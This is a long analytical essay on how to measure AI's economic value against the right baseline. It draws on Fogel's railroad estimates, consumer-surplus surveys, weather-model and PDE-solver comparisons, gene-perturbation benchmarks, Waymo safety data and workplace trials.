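The assumption of fixed shipments gave impossible results for local routes. Taking a crop to market by wagon sometimes cost many times what the crop was worth, but the yearly value of a railway to a farmer cannot exceed the value of the crop it carries. Fogel therefore made a second estimate in which farmers abandoned the most remote land. He also used maps and gradients to plan 37 canals, about 5,000 miles in all, that investors would probably have built without railways. With these changes, the estimated saving on local farm traffic fell to as little as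 0.8% of GNP, depending on which adjustments he included.

The canal example raises the question of whether to compare a new technology with the old one as it is or as it would have become. The template software in the invoice example would presumably have improved if AI had never arrived. If its makers stopped investing in it after AI arrived, comparing AI with the 2026 version credits AI with some progress that would have happened anyway.

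Fogel's limit also depends on boats being able to carry the extra freight at the price they already charged. He defended this assumption by noting that the Erie Canal carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and had room for 10 million. The assumption is harder to defend for skilled people. If everyone who asks a chatbot a legal question went to a solicitor instead, solicitors would run out of hours and raise their fees. But few of those people would pay even the present fee, so assuming that they all would is probably a much larger error than assuming that fees would stay the same.

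### What Fogel left out

Several economists have argued that the gain from railways was larger than Fogel's upper bound, because cheap transport changed the rest of the economy. Paul David argued in 1969 that if factories make each item more cheaply as they grow, and cheap freight lets them sell to the whole country, then railways also lower the cost of making goods. He suggested that this could make the benefits ten times as large as the social saving. Leunig accepts the logic but points out that David named no industry where this had happened. Leunig's own example is the mail-order company Sears, which he says could not have supplied the country by canal with the goods in its 786-page catalogue of 1897.

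Estimates of such effects tend to be much smaller than tenfold. According to Crafts, in one simulation where cheaper transport leads firms to cluster together, the total benefit was up to 50% more than the benefit to transport users. A British estimate added about 10% for weak competition, which keeps the output of some industries too low.

Crafts thinks a more serious problem may be that the formula treats the new technology as a cheaper version of the old one. Rail passengers often paid more than a coach or boat would have cost, because trains were faster. If only fares are counted, the social saving on those journeys is negative, although the passengers plainly thought they were better off. An AI tool that costs more than the software it replaces but can do something new would also look like a loss.

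Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dropped the assumption that the same goods travel between the same places. They built a database of railways and waterways, found the cheapest route between every pair of counties, and calculated each county's "market access", which rises when it becomes cheaper to trade with other places, especially large ones. A new line hundreds of miles away can improve a county's access. They then measured how much farmland values rose where access improved between 1870 and 1890.

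Land prices can show what a railway is worth because land cannot move. If cheaper freight makes a farm more profitable, buyers bid up its price until it reflects the gain. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing all the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, and that more canals or better roads could have prevented little of the loss. The yearly loss comes to 3.2% of GNP. This is close to the 2.7% that later work attributes to Fogel, so accounting for changes in trade did not by itself overturn his result. However, the finding about canals weakened his claim that they could have replaced the railways.

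Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) find a much larger figure in *Growth Off the Rails*, using census data on manufacturing. Manufacturers spent on average only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. In a perfectly competitive economy, they would have expanded until the last dollar of sales cost a dollar to produce. Hornbeck and Rotemberg infer that something held the firms back, such as a lack of credit or too little competition.

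Suppose cheaper freight leads a flour mill to produce another $100 of flour, using $80 of grain, labour and equipment. The country gains the $20 difference, plus whatever the mill saves on transport. Fogel's formula leaves out the $20 because it assumes that the inputs would have produced just as much elsewhere. Land prices don't capture it either, because the surplus need not go to landowners. When gains like this are left out, the social saving is no longer an upper bound.

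| Estimate for 1890 | What happens without railways | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel, long-distance food trade | Wagons carry the same goods | Over a third of GNP |
| Fogel, long-distance food trade | Mainly boats carry the same goods | 0.6% of GNP |
| Fogel's 1964 book, all freight | Boats and wagons carry the same goods | At most 4.7% of GNP |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Trade adjusts and farmland loses value | 3.2% of GNP |
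| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Production moves to other counties | 5.5% of productivity, plus higher transport costs |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | Production also shrinks as people leave or never come | 26.7% of productivity, plus higher transport costs |

The last two rows differ only in what happens to the population. Hornbeck and Rotemberg get 26.7% by assuming that people would have left the United States, or never come, until those who remained were as well off as they actually were in 1890. That requires a population 66% smaller, between its actual levels in 1840 and 1870. If they remove only immigrants and the American-born children of immigrants, about a third of the population, the loss is 14%. If the population doesn't change, the loss is 5.5%. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for transport brings that to about three times his estimate.

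All these figures depend on the 20-cent gap being real. If the census missed some of the manufacturers' costs, the gap is partly an error in the data. When Hornbeck and Rotemberg remove the gap for capital, the hardest input to measure, the 26.7% falls to 20.2%. It falls to 16.5% if they assume that only manufacturing had gaps. They would find no extra effect without the gaps.

The estimate with a fixed population is the closer parallel for AI, which does not bring in millions of immigrants. The mechanism could still matter, because if AI lowers costs in an industry that produces too little, such as one with few competitors, the benefit will exceed the direct saving. But the comparison should still be with existing tools rather than unaided people, because a firm expands when its costs fall from their present level. If a firm saves 30 cents an invoice by replacing its template software, it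 will expand in response to that 30 cents, not $4.10.

Fogel deliberately left out the profits on railway investment because investors could have put the billions of dollars it took into something else at an ordinary return. Crafts contrasts this with growth accounting, the usual way of measuring a technology's contribution to growth, which counts the output from new equipment as well as any rise in efficiency. For AI, growth accounting would include the output from spending on data centres, even if the same money would have built equally productive factories. The social saving excludes that output. As a share of GDP, it equals the percentage rise in the new industry's total factor productivity (TFP) multiplied by the industry's share of GDP.

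That share is small when a technology is new. Crafts notes that railways' benefits were modest at first and grew as trains improved and people used them more. A calculation for one early year leaves out gains that arrive later, as many of electricity's did, so a low social saving for AI in 2026 would not rule out a high one in 2040.

### Computers against clerks and against older computers

Computing shows how far the two baselines can diverge as a technology keeps improving. In 1909 Burroughs, which made adding machines, published a test in which a clerk took nine minutes to add columns of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a machine. Burroughs had an interest in the result, but a sixfold gain is believable, and hand calculation was the right baseline for an office that still added by hand.

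In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) extended the comparison to modern machines. He set the baseline of one as the speed of a person with pencil and paper, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He then linked tests of addition to later tests of more complex work, since no single task suits both an adding machine and a modern computer. Depending on the standard, performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since hand calculation.

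No buyer gained a trillionfold improvement from a single replacement. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier version of the study, estimates that computer power grew perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War and by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. At the later rate, a firm that replaces its computer every three years gets a machine about 3.7 times as powerful as the last. Over 60 years, 20 such replacements multiply its computing power by about 260 billion.

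The 260 billion figure is a fair description of what six decades of engineering achieved, but it is useless for deciding whether to buy the twentieth machine, because the firm keeps the benefit of the first 19 either way. If all 20 suppliers compared their products with a clerk, they would all take credit for the same early improvements.

The total is no better as a measure of economic value. Fogel's formula would multiply the cost of hand calculation by the number of calculations computers now perform, giving many times the world's income. That total would include work nobody would have paid clerks to do, such as rendering a video game. The 3.7 can also overstate or understate the value of a new machine. A firm that already runs its payroll overnight gains almost nothing if the job takes a quarter of the time. A hospital may gain far more if the new machine makes it possible for the first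 time to produce images from its scanners.

The gain from each new computer can also shrink while the lead over hand calculation grows. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computing was still falling quickly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. Anyone who compared computers only with hand calculation would have seen the lead keep growing and might have missed the slowdown.

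### Asking people what they would give up

To value railroads, Fogel could look up what boats charged. Chatbots have no such obvious alternative, because their users might otherwise search the web, ask a friend or leave the question unanswered. Economists can avoid identifying the alternative by asking people for the smallest payment they would accept to give up a product for a stated time, a measure called willingness to accept.

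Suppose a student has a chatbot correct his French essays. Without it, he would use an ordinary grammar checker and miss some mistakes. A tutor would charge him $200 a month, but he never intended to hire one, so he might give up the chatbot for $15. The amount he would accept already reflects the grammar checker, its faults, and how much he cares about French, so the researcher doesn't need to know about any of them.

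The amount a user would accept to give up a product already accounts for its price. If a subscriber pays $20 a month for a tool that is worth $50 to her, giving it up saves her $20, so $30 is enough to compensate her. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that this amount, called willingness to accept, equals consumer surplus at the market price.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate the value of generative AI to American consumers. They surveyed 1,491 users of AI tools in July 2025 and another 1,908 in March 2026, with quotas to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. They offered each person one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and asked whether the person would accept it to give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month.

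A single yes or no doesn't show a person's exact price, but the offer that half of the people who receive it accept is the median willingness to accept. The researchers fitted a curve to the share who refused at each amount. The area under the curve, up to $500, gives the mean, which they multiplied by the number of adult users and by 12 months.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
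| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users in the US | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The lab's latest survey, from July 2026, raises the total to $183 billion. All the growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

The mean is much higher than the median. In March 2026 half of all users would have given up every AI tool for a month for less than the price of a cheap lunch. If everyone had valued AI at the median, the yearly total would have been about $16 billion, not $172 billion. The mean is the right figure for a total because the few people with very high values add to that total, but it makes the estimate depend on a small group. The researchers report that 12% of respondents refused even $500. The calculation counts each of them at $500, so together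 they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean.

If those people would also have refused $1,000, the cap makes the mean too low by at least $60 a month per user. But if they refused because they disliked the question or didn't believe that anyone would pay them, the mean is far too high. Nobody in the survey had to turn down real money, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones. They argue that such a bias would affect both surveys, so the change over time is more reliable than the level.

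The estimated 48% rise in surplus, to $172 billion in March 2026, depends partly on an old adoption rate. To estimate the number of users in July 2025, the researchers used a February survey that put adoption at 48%. The same series shows 52% in May and 55% in August. Using those rates instead would put the July surplus at $126–133 billion and the rise at 29–37%. The March 2026 figure also uses an older rate, from November, but adoption was growing more slowly by then.

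Another objection is that adding the $172 billion to an estimate of productivity gains could count some benefits twice. Almost half of the respondents used AI for work, and they valued it more than the others did. Some of that value is presumably time saved in their jobs, which may also show up in their employers' output. The survey leaves out harms and benefits to other people, such as the reader of a chatbot-written complaint. Respondents may also forget the AI inside search engines and customer service, which would make their answers too low.

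The month-long period also matters because it limits people to the alternatives they can find right away. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people might require more than 12 times the monthly payment to give up AI for a year. That could be true for someone who can put off a coding project for a month but not for a year. But over a year people would also find better substitutes, relearn skills or hire someone, and their monthly loss would fall.

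Fogel's calculation allowed for more of this adjustment. Seven of the 43 most important eastern and southern markets stood on waterways that had fallen out of use because of the railways, and he assumed that boats would have used them again. A survey in 1890 would have asked merchants about a month without trains, while those waterways were still out of use. Willingness to accept can therefore rise without any improvement in AI, if the websites and reference books people used before have disappeared or people have lost the habit of using them. Such a rise reflects greater dependence on AI, but the survey results would look the same if the product had improved.

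### Losing one chatbot or all of them

The survey asked about losing every AI tool at once, so its results do not show what any single tool is worth. Suppose a woman uses two chatbots. Compared with having no AI, the better one is worth $50 a month to her and the other $45. She would give up the better one for $5, because she could switch to the other. She would give up the other for nothing, but she would want $50 to give up both.

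| What she gives up | What she uses instead | Her loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| The better chatbot | The other chatbot | $5 |
| The other chatbot | The better chatbot | $0 |
| Both | Web search and her own effort | $50 |

Adding up the losses for each chatbot gives $5, a tenth of what the two are worth together. Splitting the $50 evenly between them would overstate each one's value, since she would lose far less than $25 if only one company closed. Leunig describes a similar argument about transport by the economic historian Stanley Lebergott, that if railways and canals both survive in open competition, neither can be cheaper overall, so the social saving must be zero. Leunig objects that this holds only if the two are perfect substitutes. For many users, chatbots may be nearly perfect substitutes.

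Brynjolfsson and colleagues have no direct estimate of how much value people would lose if they lost a single AI tool, but they have indirect evidence. Their respondents used 2.6 AI products on average. Using several did not significantly change how much people valued AI, which the researchers read as a possible sign that the typical user can easily replace one tool with another. Whether people used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude also made no significant difference. A survey that offered people money to give up only their favourite chatbot would test this directly.

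If chatbots are close substitutes, a company can charge its customers little more than they would lose by moving to a rival. This may be why consumers keep so much of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at about $14.2 billion in 2025, around an eighth of the surplus they estimated for the United States alone that year. Similarly, Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculate that railway owners received only 7% of the yearly return that society got from the investment.

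## Does AI outperform existing specialised software?

The closest AI equivalent to Fogel's comparison of trains with boats is a test in which an AI system and the best existing program do the same job. Weather forecasting has some of the most thorough tests of this kind because forecasters can check every prediction against what happened.

### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two forecasting systems side by side. The older one, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves physical equations for each cell. The newer one, the AIFS, is a neural network that learned from weather data going back to 1979 to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead (Moldovan, Pinnington et al., 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). It uses each prediction as the starting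 point for the next, and 40 of these steps make a ten-day forecast.

The AIFS is usually more accurate than the IFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports errors 5–15% lower for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. Moldovan and colleagues measured a gain of 12 to 24 hours, so a six-day AIFS forecast is about as good as an IFS forecast for five to five and a half days. The AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on one graphics chip. A second version makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is. According to ECMWF, this version runs more than ten times as fast as its physics-based counterpart and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

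The IFS is still better at some things. It works on a 9 km grid, while the AIFS works on a 31 km grid. The AIFS predicts heavy rain too rarely and underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones, although it predicts their tracks better. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared both systems' wind forecasts with measurements from 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. The IFS was substantially better at every forecast range. When they statistically corrected the forecasts for past errors, its lead shrank and was mostly limited to the first few days of the forecast.

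The energy saving is also smaller in practice than it sounds. The AIFS starts from a description of the current atmosphere that the physics-based system, the IFS, produces. As long as ECMWF runs both, the AIFS slightly increases total energy use, and users gain better and earlier forecasts. The two systems are hard to separate. When ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, it had to adapt the AIFS to the new starting data, and ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that some scores still got worse, most of all in the Arctic.

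Researchers disagree about whether AI predicts record-breaking weather better than physics-based models do. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues collected cases from 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a location broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. There were 162,751 such cases for heat alone. ECMWF's most detailed single physics-based forecast had smaller errors than three leading AI models at almost every lead time, and the AI models did worse the more the weather exceeded the old record.

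Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that the comparison was unfair. These AI models were trained to minimise squared errors, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a day has an even chance of reaching 34°C or a record 40°C, they predict 37°C and miss the record. This can explain why they predict too few records, but not why ECMWF's forecast had smaller errors. A forecast that picked 34°C or 40°C at random would have a larger average squared error than a forecast of 37°C, even on the days that reached 40°C. Part of ECMWF's lead probably has another cause, such as its finer grid.

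Wessel and colleagues tested sets of 50 or more forecasts for each day of 2022. When heat broke a record, the temperature exceeded every physics-based forecast in the set in 39–45% of cases, compared with 9–17% for the AI system WeatherNext 2. But weather services rarely publish raw physics-based forecasts. A simple statistical correction, with six coefficients for each place and forecast range, cut the physics-based system's figure to 9–16%, about the same as the AI's.

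Both AI systems in the study still outperformed the corrected forecasts on broader scores, which also penalise false alarms. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

| Three days ahead | Lower error than raw physics-based forecasts | Lower error than corrected ones |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2, all temperatures | 25% | 13% |
| WeatherGen, all temperatures | 17% | 3–4% |
| WeatherNext 2, record heat | 24% | 12% |
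| WeatherGen, record heat | 21% | 8% |

The correction roughly halves WeatherNext 2's lead and removes most of WeatherGen's lead for ordinary temperatures. A national weather service that already corrects its forecasts should therefore expect the gains in the last column.

These results also depend on which record of past weather the forecasts are scored against. One reconstruction of 2022 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and another contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The AI systems clearly won on the second, which resembles the data they had been tuned on, but had no consistent lead on the first. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations support the AI systems. WeatherNext 2 beat the raw physics-based forecasts of record heat at those stations by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead.

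### Equations for fluids

Weather models solve equations for moving fluids, and engineers solve similar ones to study wings, pipes and plasmas. Many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 76 papers reporting that a neural network beat a standard method at this task. They judged that 60 of these papers (79%) had compared the network with a weak baseline.

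A baseline can be weak because it is more accurate than it needs to be. Suppose a standard program takes 80 seconds to solve a two-dimensional problem with an error of 0.01%, and a network takes one second with an error of 1%. The network looks 80 times as fast. But if the program uses grid cells four times as wide, it needs one-sixteenth as many and can usually take time steps four times as long, so it finishes in about 1.25 seconds. With a common type of method, the error grows with the square of the cell width, so it rises to 0.16%. The program is then almost as fast as the network and about six times as accurate. McGreivy and Hakim's first rule is therefore to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.

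A baseline can also be weak because it uses an inefficient method for the equation being solved, so the second rule is to use an efficient one. The best standard methods can be orders of magnitude faster than others, and choosing one takes expertise that machine learning researchers often lack.

McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method beat the network in seven of them. These are four of the ten:

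| Equation | Network's published speed | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Advection (a pattern carried along by a current) | 24× faster | 10× slower |
| Burgers' equation (a simple model of shock waves) | Up to 1,000× faster | 10× slower |
| Poisson's equation (used to find pressure) | 12× faster | 35–500× slower |
| Navier–Stokes (flow of a liquid) | Up to 1,000× faster | 7× faster |

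In the last row, the network is still seven times as fast, which could be very useful. But these figures leave out the time needed to generate training data and train the network. If that takes as long as 1,000 ordinary simulations, the network saves time overall only after about 1,170 runs.

Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, and failures rarely appeared in print. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 gave only positive ones. McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 papers on a type of network that experts know to be slower than standard methods, and only seven mentioned its speed relative to those methods.

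The review stopped in April 2023 and left out weather models, so it can't show how good today's networks are. Newer work suggests the problem remains. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) re-tested a study that had no standard method as a baseline, and got errors 2 to 40 times as large as the published ones on every non-trivial case. In *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026), the best of 16 networks had an error of 0.030 after 20 steps, while an ordinary simulation on a coarse grid had 0.0048. That comparison covers only accuracy, so a network could still be worth using if it were fast enough.

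*DGNet* (2026) makes the comparison better. It ran a standard solver on grids of different resolutions and plotted the time each run took against its error. At high accuracy, the network matched the solver on a fine grid in a fraction of the time. This meets the first rule. It meets the second only if a specialist would not have chosen a faster solver for that equation.

### Predicting the effects of changing a gene

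Making one gene in a cell more active may change the activity of thousands of others. Drug researchers would like to predict these changes without running every experiment, and several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells to do so.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven of these networks, although three were not designed for the task. The main dataset came from an experiment that activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs.

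The baseline adds together the effects of activating each gene alone, and uses no data on pairs. If activating gene A raises the activity of a third gene by two units (on a logarithmic scale) and activating gene B raises it by one, the baseline predicts that activating both will raise it by three. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the baseline, averaged over the 1,000 most active genes.

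The researchers also tested predictions for single genes that the networks had not seen anyone alter. None of the networks they could test consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average effect of the alterations in the training data. The researchers asked the networks' developers to check their code, which makes it less likely that they had used the networks badly. They also suggest why earlier papers had found better results for the networks. In one, the linear baseline seems to have been set up to predict no change for any unfamiliar gene. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple method beat the best networks.

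*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* gives the main reply to these tests, attributing the networks' poor results largely to the metrics. The objection is reasonable, because if most genes barely react to an experiment, a prediction that nothing happens will have a small average error but be useless to a drug researcher. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* adds that benchmarks mix easy and hard cases. Simple rules nearly solve about 40% of the cases, leaving a network little room to do better on those.

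*OCCAM* (2026), a newer network, performs well or badly depending on the metric. It came first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other networks, but in only 5 of 12 when the simple baselines were included. In a familiar type of cell, its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.40 with the real ones, compared with 0.23 for a baseline that copies the effect of the same alteration in other cells. In an unfamiliar type called H1, all five networks had errors at least ten times as large as those of a baseline that predicts no change. Yet OCCAM was better than the simple baselines at telling the effects of different alterations apart. It might therefore help a laboratory choose which genes to test next, but assuming no change gives more accurate activity levels in H1 cells.

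### Driverless cars and driver assistance

Tests of driverless cars usually compare them with human drivers, many of whom now drive cars with software that brakes in an emergency or keeps them in their lane. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a study that compared its taxis both with human drivers in general and with those whose cars have such software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results, which cover 25.3 million miles in four American cities.

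| Waymo's reduction in insurance claims | Property damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with all drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Compared with drivers of the newest cars | 86% | 90% |

The stricter baseline lowered both figures by only two percentage points, but it lowered the number of claims prevented by much more. If average drivers cause 100 injury claims over some distance, Waymo causes 8. If that is 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars cause, those drivers must cause about 80. Waymo therefore prevents 92 claims compared with average drivers and about 72 compared with drivers of the newest cars, which is about a fifth fewer. For property damage, it prevents about a sixth fewer. The software in newer cars may not explain all of this difference, since people who buy them may also drive differently.

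Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, reported by Fortune, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If drivers of the newest cars have 20% fewer injury crashes than average, as the claims data suggest, Waymo's cars would still have about 78% fewer than those drivers. The older software would have to improve a great deal to match Waymo.

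### Scripts and AI agents in the office

There is little good evidence on office work, especially for document software such as the templates in the invoice example. Companies have long used scripts, known as robotic process automation, to click through websites and copy data between programs. An AI agent can do the same work from written instructions. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, searched four databases for experiments comparing AI agents with these scripts on real healthcare work. They found none, so they ran their own.

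A breast specialist in Brazil had been downloading her patients' scan reports from a laboratory's website by hand. Schulz and colleagues built a script and an AI agent to do it, then ran both on the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

| Both rounds together | Script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports downloaded, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Wrong or duplicate files downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
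| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The script was better on every measure, but the test favoured it. The website's layout stayed the same, so the test didn't show whether the agent could cope with a redesign that would break a script. The agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model much less capable than the best models of 2026. A stronger model might have found every report, though perhaps at a higher price.

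The costs cover computing but not programmers' time, which could easily matter more. The agent costs about 16 cents more per report, or $11 for the 71 reports in one round. If a redesign broke the script and a programmer needed two hours at $80 an hour to repair it, the $160 repair would equal the agent's extra cost for about 1,000 reports. A clinic with a few dozen patients might be better off with an agent that needs no repairs, while a hospital that downloads 1,000 reports a day would be better off keeping the script even if it broke every week. This assumes that the agent would still work after the redesign, which nobody has tested here. The agent also relied on hand-written code to filter and save the reports, and that code might need repairs too.

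Firms can use AI and specialised software together. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that many established automation platforms now let users add steps that call an AI agent, for example to draft a reply to a customer's email. A firm can keep its script for the fixed steps and pay for AI only where the work varies. Schulz and colleagues also describe earlier research in which a language model writes the script once, and the firm then runs it without further AI costs. In that case, AI makes the older kind of software cheaper to produce.

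### Why some leads survive a stronger baseline

Using a stronger baseline reversed the result for the advection equation but barely changed Waymo's percentages. In both cases, AI's lead over the stronger baseline equals AI's lead over the weaker baseline divided by the stronger baseline's lead over the weaker one.

| | AI against the weaker baseline | Stronger baseline against the weaker one | AI against the stronger baseline |
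|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, injury claims | 12.5× better | 1.25× better | 10× better |
| WeatherNext 2, temperature error | 1.33× better | 1.16× better | 1.15× better |
| Network for advection, speed | 24× better | 240× better | 10× worse |

Whether AI outperforms an older tool therefore depends on how close that tool already is to the best possible result. A solver for the advection equation works from the exact equation, and specialists have spent decades making such solvers efficient. A network trained on a solver's output can hardly become more accurate than the solver, so it can compete only on speed. Physics-based weather models have more room for improvement because they must approximate processes too small for their grid, such as those in individual clouds. The AIFS learns from data that include real measurements, so it can pick up patterns that those approximations miss. Driver assistance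 also leaves room for improvement because a person still makes most of the decisions, and most of that person's mistakes remain possible.

AI can also have an advantage where the older tool cannot do part of the work. Template software can't read an invoice whose layout nobody has marked up. The sum rule for genes only adds the genes' separate effects, so it can't predict a surprising effect from two together. But handling these cases helps only if the answers are good. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 surprising effects in their data on gene pairs, and none of the networks detected them better than a rule that predicts no change in the cell. An agent that keeps working after a website's redesign saves a programmer's time, but in the first round of the Brazilian test the agent missed 7% of the reports. If that happened every time, someone at the clinic would have to find the missing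 ones.

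## What have trials of AI at work compared it with?

Office workers usually add AI to the software they already have, so testing AI against a single program shows only part of its value to their employer. To measure AI's effect on their work, researchers give it to some workers and not to others. The group without AI is the control arm, and the difference between the two groups' results is AI's uplift.

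The tools available to the control group determine what a trial's uplift measures. If the control group had only their own knowledge, the uplift is the gain over unaided people. If they kept their usual software, it is the gain over that software, which is the gain an employer can expect.

### No outside help

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. Participants had to write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some, chosen at random, could use a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 that already had the report. The researchers told everyone not to consult outside sources, so participants in the control group had only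 the report and their own knowledge.

The researchers measured scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary from person to person. Without the AI chatbot, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less. Access to the chatbot raised scores by 1.24 among the less educated and 0.83 among the more educated, which shrank the gap to 0.14. On average, less educated people with the chatbot scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than more educated people without it.

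An AI model graded the replies, and it might have favoured text written by another AI. But two economics students graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used the chatbot, and their scores closely matched the model's.

These are gains over unaided people. At work, the same people could have searched the web, copied an earlier reply or asked a colleague. Web search might not have helped much here, because the report contained everything they needed. The more important missing tool was AI, which the control arm was banned from using even though many of them already had it. About 68% of the less educated participants and 77% of the more educated had used AI before the experiment, and the researchers suspect that 13% of the control arm secretly used it during the task.

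### The internet without AI

AI companies and governments worry that chatbots could teach the skills for producing a virus to people who would misuse them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI adds to what people can already learn by looking up practical skills online. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to spend eight weeks on five tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus.

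The control arm could use the web, including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries above search results. The other arm had the same web access plus the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025. Neither arm got human guidance.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did, as did five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the group without AI to succeed. They calculate that, at the actual rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

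The individual tasks are more informative. In the AI arm, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the control arm, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average in the tasks they didn't finish. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, although anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times would fit the data.

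An unaided control arm would have made the same chatbots look far more useful. If only 5% of people could have worked out how to grow the cells with no source of information, the AI arm's 69% would be a gain of 64 percentage points, but the web alone would account for 50 of those points. Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense for manual work, where it helps to see someone do it.

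Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it was helping. The chatbots often got the DNA task wrong, for example by recommending the wrong materials. The models are now more than a year old, so newer ones might do better.

Because the AI arm could also search the web, the trial doesn't show what happens when people use AI *instead* of a search engine. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They randomly assigned people to research and compare products with either a traditional search engine or an AI search tool. The AI group finished sooner and made fewer queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool's information was reliable, but they tended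 to rely on the tool even when it was wrong, at the risk of less accurate decisions.

### Customer support with the usual tools

In workplace trials, the control group usually keeps working as before. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. The AI tool, built on GPT-3, read each chat as it happened, suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents.

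Just under a third of the agents got the tool, most of them between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The AI supplier had only two people to train them, so agents on the same team often started months apart. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had the tool with similar colleagues who were still without it.

The size of the gain depends heavily on whom they are compared with:

| Comparison for agents with AI, who resolved 2.5 issues an hour | Issues an hour without AI | Apparent gain |
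|---|---|---|
| Agents who never got the tool | 1.7 | 47% |
| The same group of agents before they got it | 2.0 | 25% |
| Estimate that adjusts for the agent, the month and experience | – | 15% |

The top row is misleading because managers gave the tool to agents who were already better than average. The middle row still includes some improvement that would have happened anyway as agents gained experience. The adjusted estimate of 15% is the paper's main result. The researchers also found similar effects in a small randomised pilot that the company ran with about 50 workers.

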